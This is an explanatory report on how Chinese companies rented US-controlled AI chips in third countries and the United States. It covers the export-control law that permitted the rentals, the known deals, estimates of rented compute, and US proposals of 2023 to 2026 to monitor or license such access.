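# Chinese firms' rented access to US-controlled AI chips

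## Why could Chinese firms legally rent chips they were barred from buying?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced artificial-intelligence chips to China. For the next four years, Chinese companies could still lawfully use the same chips by renting time on them over the internet, whether the data center was in Malaysia or Virginia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for large rentals through data centers abroad. Renting had been legal because US export law regulates the movement of items from one place or holder to another, and renting a chip over the internet does not move it.

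An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. A company that needs thousands of these chips can rent them, by the hour or on multi-year contracts, from a cloud provider that buys them and installs them in its data center. The customer logs in from elsewhere, sends programs and data, and gets results back. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and using a chip from another location is called remote access.

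An export license is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licenses for American goods with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### A law about movement

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology (meaning technical know-how), and they apply when an item leaves the United States, goes from one foreign country to another, or passes to a new user or a new use inside a foreign country. Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, wrote that export control "primarily addresses movement", whereas privacy and security law concern who has access to something. The definition of an export also predates the modern internet, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means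 for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), and its drafters had physical shipments in mind.

In October 2008 an applicant asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied the following January with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts one applicant describes. It concluded that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become the exporter of any results the customer downloaded. However, a provider that also sent the customer controlled software, or manuals and technical advice that were not public, could be exporting those.

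The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the subject in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), a reply to someone who wanted to let foreign customers use software on a server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that this did not export the software, because customers only sent in data and received the processed data back. The letter cites and extends the 2009 opinion, but it is about software. The legal case for renting chips therefore rests on the 2009 opinion, which is a fairly slight basis for it. Latham & Watkins note that the opinions are specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

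One passage of the 2009 letter shows that BIS could regulate access when it chose to. A standing exemption let exporters ship certain powerful computers without individual licenses, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied after such a computer went to a cloud operator. But it weakened the condition considerably by dropping it where a cloud spread its work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

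### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The rule of October 7, 2022 required a license to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China or Macau. BIS said it aimed to slow China's military modernization, including its use of AI and supercomputers to design weapons. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips.

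A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. Chips that stayed under the old limits had turned out to be useful for training advanced AI. BIS therefore dropped the limit on data exchange and restated the other limit as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China. The fastest version of the H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A second test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. According to its summary of the rule, BIS added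 this test to prevent future workarounds.

The more important change for renting was the headquarters test, which took effect in November 2023. The 2022 chip controls were based on destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could buy chips as long as they stayed out of China. Under the headquarters test, a seller needed a license wherever the chips were going if it knew that the recipient, or the recipient's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS said that without the test, Chinese companies could set up data centers in other countries and continue training their models there.

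BIS had seen that computing could move abroad, and its 2023 rule closed the route in which a Chinese company owned the machines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered this the most important route in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*. The 2023 rule document also discussed Chinese companies paying to use machines that somebody else owned. One commenter had warned that Chinese workloads could shift to rented computers in other countries, "possibly including those in the United States". BIS answered that it shared the concern and was still evaluating what to do. It asked the public what further rules IaaS might need, how a provider could recognize a customer developing a large model with dangerous capabilities, and how much providers would have to change. These requests for comment bound nobody, so renters' legal position remained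 as the 2009 letter had described it.

### A Shanghai company and 1,000 H100s

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai wants to use 1,000 H100s for an ordinary commercial purpose. It is not on any blacklist and has no military customers.

| Route | Lawful without a license before November 2026? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Import the chips to Shanghai | No | Their destination is China |
| Buy them through a Singapore subsidiary | No, from November 17, 2023 | The ultimate parent is in Shanghai |
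| Rent them in Malaysia from a non-Chinese provider | Yes | The provider receives the chips and the customer receives none |
| Rent them in Virginia | Yes | The chips never leave the United States |

A Chinese company's supplier could always apply for a license to export the chips to China, but under the 2023 rule BIS presumed it would refuse. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register softened that policy by setting conditions for licensed shipments of some advanced chips. Among other things, sales of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its sales to customers in the United States, and the Chinese recipient had to screen its own users to keep prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely.

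**Buying through Singapore.** The law here was firm, but its status was confusing for about a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to a different section of the EAR. In May 2025 BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the question as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had used the opening to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without licenses.

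On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement dated from November 2023, predated the Diffusion Rule, and still applied to every destination outside the United States. Beijing objected, but the lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new curb, and the BIS text supports their reading. Bona fide data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using the chips they already held, "until further notice". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which could matter a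 good deal to a joint venture. The guidance covers who may receive chips and does not address renting them.

In the third-country route, a Malaysian provider buys the chips and rents them to a Chinese firm. Shipping the chips to Malaysia is an export, but before November 2026 BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for such a sale if the buyer was not Chinese. Under the 2009 reasoning, the rental is not an export because nothing is shipped.

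The rental could itself have been a regulated transfer inside Malaysia if the Shanghai company counted as a new user of the chips. BIS addressed a related question in 2023, when a commenter asked about repairs. It replied that sending a machine out to a repair shop is a transfer, but repairing it on the owner's premises is not, provided the owner keeps "possession and control". A chip in the provider's own rack looks much more like the second case, though BIS was not discussing tenants. If the Shanghai company owned the provider, however, the chips were going to a Chinese subsidiary and the Singapore answer applied.

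Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that BIS could have restricted these rentals all along by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but didn't use that authority. That seems right where a license was required, but Malaysia had no license requirement in force until BIS imposed one in the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records. The company's order of 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, would now also exceed the new rule's threshold, which is 12 million TPP according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

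When a Chinese firm rents chips in the United States, for example in Virginia, neither the sale of the chips nor the rental is an export. Tan points out that BIS's export powers don't cover even the sale of chips to a foreign company's American subsidiary for use in the United States. Since no license is involved, BIS can't restrict these rentals through license conditions. Members of Congress who wanted to cover them therefore proposed changing the statute through the Remote Access Security Act.

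### What remained illegal

The 2009 letter that freed cloud providers from the EAR also included a limit. Under a separate provision, a US person needs a license for any service, including computing time, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, China among them, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work. But the applicant had told BIS that a provider cannot see what its customers run, and BIS did not require it to look, so a provider that noticed nothing had little risk of violating the provision.

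On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to strengthen its earlier guidance with the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which it presented as an update to the earlier advisory opinions. The statement lists activities that may need a license: shipping chips to a provider that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, transferring, for the same purpose, chips that a provider already holds, and, for US persons, supporting such training.

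Under the sentence that introduces that list, a license may be required when there is knowledge that the *model* will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without that condition, the list would cover the Shanghai company's rental in Malaysia and probably the one in Virginia. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the existing "catch-all" controls on which BIS relied have the same trigger. The better reading is therefore that training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer stayed lawful. The statement did not mention running a finished model. It did add a warning that foreign companies that trained models for Chinese parties might be put on the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule.

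The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign parties to whom nobody may send specified American items without a license. A listing could ruin a data center that depends on Nvidia chips. A listed Chinese customer also could not lawfully receive chips, controlled software or technical help without a license, but computing time was not an item under the 2009 letter's reasoning. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* proposed using customer checks to restrict listed firms in particular, which suggests that listing alone had not cut them off. The 2009 letter also warned that, under separate sanctions rules, the Treasury Department might require its own license for services to certain countries or persons.

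Diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a buyer or country that the rules forbid, was illegal throughout. Shipping servers to Malaysia and then trucking them to China is smuggling, regardless of how the paperwork describes it. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that BIS published guidance on spotting diversion on the same day as the training statement. Nobody may proceed with a later transaction knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur, and BIS added that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out.

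## Which Chinese firms rented chips abroad, and how much computing power did they get?

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, have rented controlled chips outside China or signed contracts to do so. One detailed estimate puts the total for all Chinese firms at the computing power of about 1 million H100 chips. Deals for which the number of chips is known or can be calculated come to roughly an eighth of that.

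### From tenders to billion-dollar contracts

In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance, which created TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle inside the United States. Little is known about other rentals of this kind. Tan thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, but none would tell him.

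Reuters reported in the same year that Chinese state-linked bodies had sought access to restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Tan counts at least eleven such bodies. This comes from tender documents, in which public bodies announce what they want to buy, so it is good evidence that they wanted the chips but weaker evidence that they used them.

A more definite case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing leading model but far too few to train a new one.

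Larger companies were also renting chips abroad, on a larger scale. Also in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The next month, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, or about $80,000 per chip. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

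In July 2026 the White House made an accusation against Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, over computing in Thailand. Around December 1, the Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, had about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Tencent would use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

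### ByteDance

ByteDance appears in more of these deals than any other Chinese company. The strongest evidence is for its deal in Norway, because it comes from Nscale's own paperwork for a US stock listing. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Nscale's main filings did not mention ByteDance directly, but a supporting document listed Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, as a significant customer. Spring got access to more than 2,000 B200s in Nscale's Norwegian data center and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

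ByteDance's biggest rented site may well be a cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk treats this cluster as the largest variable in its estimate of all Chinese rentals, which suggests it is very big and poorly documented.

ByteDance was also working with Nvidia through Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ChinaTalk. In September 2026 Aolani announced 22,000 more Nvidia chips for Malaysia and the Philippines, due in early 2027, which would bring its total above 48,000. That implies about 26,000 chips in earlier deployments. In the announcement, Aolani described its customers only in general terms, and ByteDance's share of the chips is unknown.

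The largest numbers come from DayOne, a Singapore data center company that began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS and became independent in 2025. Its filing for a US stock listing in the autumn of 2026 shows that one unnamed customer supplied nearly 70% of its revenue in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. The Information identified the customer as ByteDance. 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) gives DayOne's revenue as $484 million for 2025 and $512 million for the first half of 2026, so ByteDance would have paid it somewhat under $700 million over those eighteen months.

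By September 2026 ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts at DayOne sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026). That would power at most about 400,000 chips, based on the ratio at Aolani, which has a little over 100 megawatts for 48,000 chips. The actual number is probably much lower, because ByteDance booked the capacity for its video and e-commerce businesses, which also need a lot of ordinary servers, and DayOne is still building much of what it has sold.

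There is also a legal reason not to treat the megawatts as a measure of chips. DayOne leases space, power and cooling, usually for 10 to 15 years, and its customers install their own servers. Because of the headquarters test, any controlled chips that ByteDance lawfully uses in a DayOne building would normally have to belong to another company. That company could be Oracle, DayOne's second-largest customer, which accounted for about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

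### How Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed worked

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023 and that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals there from 2024 and 2025. Its main story ran as AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the sums in Singapore dollars in the headline, and its list of the biggest entries as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Together they show how many companies can stand between a Chinese customer and a chip:

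1. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, orders computing power from Megaspeed and pays a deposit.
2. Megaspeed obtains computing power through its own group. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, count seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, and the cloud-services agreements between the Singapore and Malaysian units come to about $300 million.
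3. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, buys the servers. Its main supplier is Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist since 2023.
4. A landlord provides the building and electricity. YTL DC South, for example, agreed to supply 96 megawatts in Malaysia for seven years, for $897 million.

Speedmatrix received the servers and Apex got only the use of them, so the sale needed no license on Apex's account.

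Some machines can be traced through these layers because the same figures appear in different records. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 "computing modules" for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each. At that price a module is almost certainly a full rack. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 chips and performs 180 petaflops (180 quadrillion operations a second) at 16-bit precision, so 249 racks would perform 44,820 petaflops. One Apex agreement, for $1.1 billion, adds exactly that much capacity. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. These matches are hard to explain unless Speedmatrix was buying hardware to fill specific orders from Alibaba.

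Alibaba also seems to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 modules, or roughly $3.4 million each. That is slightly more than Speedmatrix's basic price per GB300 rack and somewhat less than its price with the extra components it ordered. The comparison is rough because the March systems may have been a different Blackwell model. Still, a customer that deposits nearly the full price of the machines takes on much of an owner's financial risk, even though someone else legally owns them. Reuters has separately reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia.

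The $13.3 billion headline total adds together deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure Megaspeed's revenue or the value of the chips. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used the computing power.

### Megaspeed as a suspected smuggler

Megaspeed's rental of computing power to Alibaba was lawful if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned. But US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The same company could do both, and keeping servers in a warehouse, supposedly for a cloud customer, would make smuggling easier to hide.

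According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

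The New York Times gave a messier account of that handover, summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel told the Commerce agents by email that Jeff Kessler, a senior official in the department, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet the general counsel. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told them to continue and follow the rules strictly. Some officials worried that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement, issued eight days after the Times story, was presented as a correction of inaccurate reporting but did not mention the emails. In both accounts, the case is now criminal.

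Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 racks through Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It is unknown whether Aivres delivered them. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company.

Reuters found no entry in the records showing that chips reached China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) is more incriminating. It reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, which are controlled, in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, who ran the company. This does not by itself prove that Megaspeed sent the chips.

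On November 23, 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex because of the risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, resigned on November 12 after press reports connected him with her and with alleged smuggling. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23. It said it had taken advice from senior US officials and saw no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. China calls the accusations against it groundless.

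### Estimates of the total

Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk, published earlier in 2026, adds up the supply of AI computing that Chinese companies can obtain from all sources. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation built on reported projects and tenders |
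| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Shipment figures |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales data and company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Two simulations, for 2024 and 2025 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

By the table's central estimates, Chinese firms got more than twice as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, and renting made up over a third of all the computing power available to them. Rented computing power was still well below the 1.8 million H100-equivalents physically in China. Smuggling could conceivably have been a larger source than renting, because the top of the smuggling range is more than double the bottom of the rental range.

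The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, then had a computer repeatedly draw a value from every range and add the values up to get a range of totals. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Nobody can check this multiplier, and he calls this part of the work "the mother of all uncertainties".

The smuggling figure has similar problems. The 2024 estimate is a median of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose range runs from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, Zakaria ran his own simulation and got 240,000 H100-equivalents. He raised that median by 30%, to 312,000, after news broke of a single criminal case in which executives of the server maker Supermicro were accused of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

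The unit is also biased toward some chips because it leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running finished models. Nvidia's H20, which Chinese firms bought legally in large numbers, counts as about 15% of an H100, although Zakaria thinks it may be the better chip for that work.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, his colleague Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating demand. He estimated that China's AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Because chips that serve users are idle part of the time, he divided by 55% to get 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. He divided the sum by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

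The calculation that matches Zakaria's total seems to count idle chips twice in its last step. It divides 431,000 by 20%, the assumed share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 431,000 already includes idle chips. Spreading Corvino's training budget evenly over the year adds about 34,000 working H100-equivalents to the 237,000, and dividing that sum by 20% gives around 1.4 million. Even with this correction, his method does not separate rented chips from owned ones, so it cannot confirm the rental figure.

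A more direct check is to add up the deals with a chip count. The table below counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk does, and applies the same ratio to the other Blackwell chips. The Alibaba row assumes 72 chips per GB300 rack and the usual eight per H200 server.

| Renter and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 6,000 | Newspaper investigation |
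| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | Reported contract |
| ByteDance, Norway | Over 2,000 B200 | 5,000 | Company filing |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | 15,000 | Unnamed sources; future use |
| Alibaba, through Megaspeed | About 17,900 GB300 and 18,000 H200 | 63,000 | Internal records; delivery unconfirmed |

These deals come to about 126,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for rentals, and half of that capacity is hardware that may never have arrived. The remaining 88% includes Oracle's cluster in Johor and other large sites that certainly or probably exist, but their size and the share of each that Chinese customers use are inferred. Even the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 600,000, is nearly five times what these deals provide.

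## Should the rentals be watched or licensed? The proposals of 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, officials and legislators in Washington proposed two ways of dealing with Chinese firms' rentals. One was to watch them by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report foreigners who trained powerful AI models. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it. The other was to license them by giving BIS the same power over remote access that it has over exports. The House of Representatives passed bills to do this in September 2024 and January 2026. The 2024 bill stalled in the Senate, and the 2026 bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026.

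The idea of watching rentals came from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their clients are. In October 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. They thought rentals could be controlled more precisely than sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. Earlier that year, two CSET papers had set out options for controlling cloud access.

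A stricter House bill from 2023, the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act, aimed to stop firms in China from using controlled chips through the cloud. It did not become law.

### The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, almost two years before the chip controls. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a concern about foreigners renting computers to train large AI models that could help with hacking.

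The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal as a warning to "foreign malicious cyber actors", but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also linked it to the chip controls. In an interview quoted in GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*, she said that controlled chips were in American cloud data centers and that the government did not want China using them to train models.

The proposal had three main parts.

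Every US provider would write and run a program for identifying its customers. It would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also have to verify the identity of any foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner. A beneficial owner was an individual who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Providers could choose how to verify identities, but they would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify each year that the program was up to date.

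**Reports on AI training.** A provider would have 15 days to tell the department about any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer would protect the finished model from theft. The department left the definition of "large" to later rules. A provider would have to report if it was aware of a high probability that a transaction met these conditions.

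The proposal's "special measures" would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners who used American cloud services for hacking, or by people in a country where many did so. Each measure would have lasted up to a year and been renewable. Under the rest of the proposal, customers risked losing access mainly if a provider could not verify their identity or if their reseller broke the rules. A Chinese company that passed the identity checks and trained an ordinary chatbot would have been reported but could have kept training, unless the Secretary acted against it, or against China as a whole, over hacking.

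The Department of Commerce proposed civil fines of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations.

### Which rentals the proposal would have covered

The duties applied to American providers and American resellers of their services. The department estimated that this meant between 25 and 1,837 firms, a wide range because it did not know how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud computing. Foreign resellers of American services would have to run the same checks, and American providers would have to drop those that did not. But the department excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, as several commenters had requested.

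Applied to the deals known today, the proposal would have missed most of them:

| Rental | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance from Oracle, in the United States | Yes | American provider |
| ByteDance from Oracle, in Malaysia | Unclear | Covered if Oracle itself is the provider, but not if a foreign subsidiary is |
| ByteDance from Nscale, in Norway | No | British provider using its own machines |
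| Tencent, in Japan | No | Japanese provider |
| Alibaba from Megaspeed, in Malaysia | No | Singapore provider |

Even when a rental was covered, the records might not have identified a Chinese parent company. ByteDance rented from Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary. Had it done the same with an American provider, the provider would have named the Singapore company and the individuals who controlled it, but not necessarily the parent company in Beijing, because the proposal defined beneficial owners as individuals.

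### Objections and outcome

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024 (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). Business groups mostly argued that the checks would not catch anybody. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, pointed out in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that hackers use stolen cards, false identities and shell companies. It added that a provider would have to check everybody to tell foreign customers from American ones, since a foreigner could claim to be American. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, made much the same case and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

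This is a good objection if the proposal is meant to stop hackers, who may need a server only for an afternoon, but a much weaker one if it is meant to cover companies that rent thousands of chips for several years. A provider negotiating a lease worth hundreds of millions of dollars has the time and a commercial reason to find out who will be paying.

Cost was another complaint. The department's figures imply that checking new customers and updating the program would cost each provider roughly $9,000 to $79,000 a year. The upper figure assumes a provider has only 1,000 new accounts to check each year, which seems far too few for Amazon or Microsoft. Voci worried more about small providers, which would have to set up compliance teams from scratch. He suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from allied countries. That would have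 saved a lot of money, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in an exempt country could have escaped the checks unless providers also looked at its parent.

The AI reports drew separate objections. ITIF argued that banks can report suspicious transactions because they see what is in them, while cloud providers generally cannot see their customers' content. It also expected developers to stay just below any threshold, and law-abiding foreign customers to move to non-American clouds to keep the US government from learning what they were training. ITIF and Voci predicted trouble with European privacy regulators.

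Feldgoise and Dohmen at CSET also worried that customers would move, although they supported customer identification. They advised BIS to delay the AI reports until allied governments had adopted similar rules, and to explain more clearly what risk the reports were meant to address. The later record of rentals from British, Japanese and Singaporean companies suggests they were right that an American rule alone would have revealed only a small part of the market.

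No final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then it had lost part of its legal basis, because President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, as a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. That order had called for the parts most relevant to Chinese AI companies, the AI training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The notice also lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under the national emergency over cyberattacks and mentions no revocation of it, so the department could still finalize the basic identity checks.

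The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also partly aimed to restrict China's use of computing power in offshore data centers, according to Miller & Chevalier. Its worldwide license requirement would have let BIS set conditions on how foreign data centers used their chips. After BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once BIS formally rescinded the rule, no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing as IaaS. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 returned to monitoring in the milder form of voluntary reporting.

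### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its permanent authority over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list throughout the statute, including the sections on licenses and penalties.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere "other than where the item is physically located". The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce has found that using the item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. It covers access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", although the bill does not lower the degree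 of intent that prosecutors must prove in criminal cases.

This definition would apply wherever the chip is, whether in Virginia or Malaysia, so it would cover the US-based rentals that BIS cannot regulate as exports. Tan thinks it makes sense to address US and foreign rentals together, because restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States.

The definition also names no country and is not limited to chips, so a future administration could apply it to customers from anywhere. During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill more narrowly. He said it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and he gave examples of high-risk uses such as surveillance, offensive hacking and training models for weapons of mass destruction. The text before the House included neither list.

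The first version, H.R. 8152, passed the House in September 2024 as part of a group of bills about China. After it stalled in the Senate, Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced H.R. 2683 in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), has two Republican sponsors, Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic ones, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed January 13 as the House bill's last action date.

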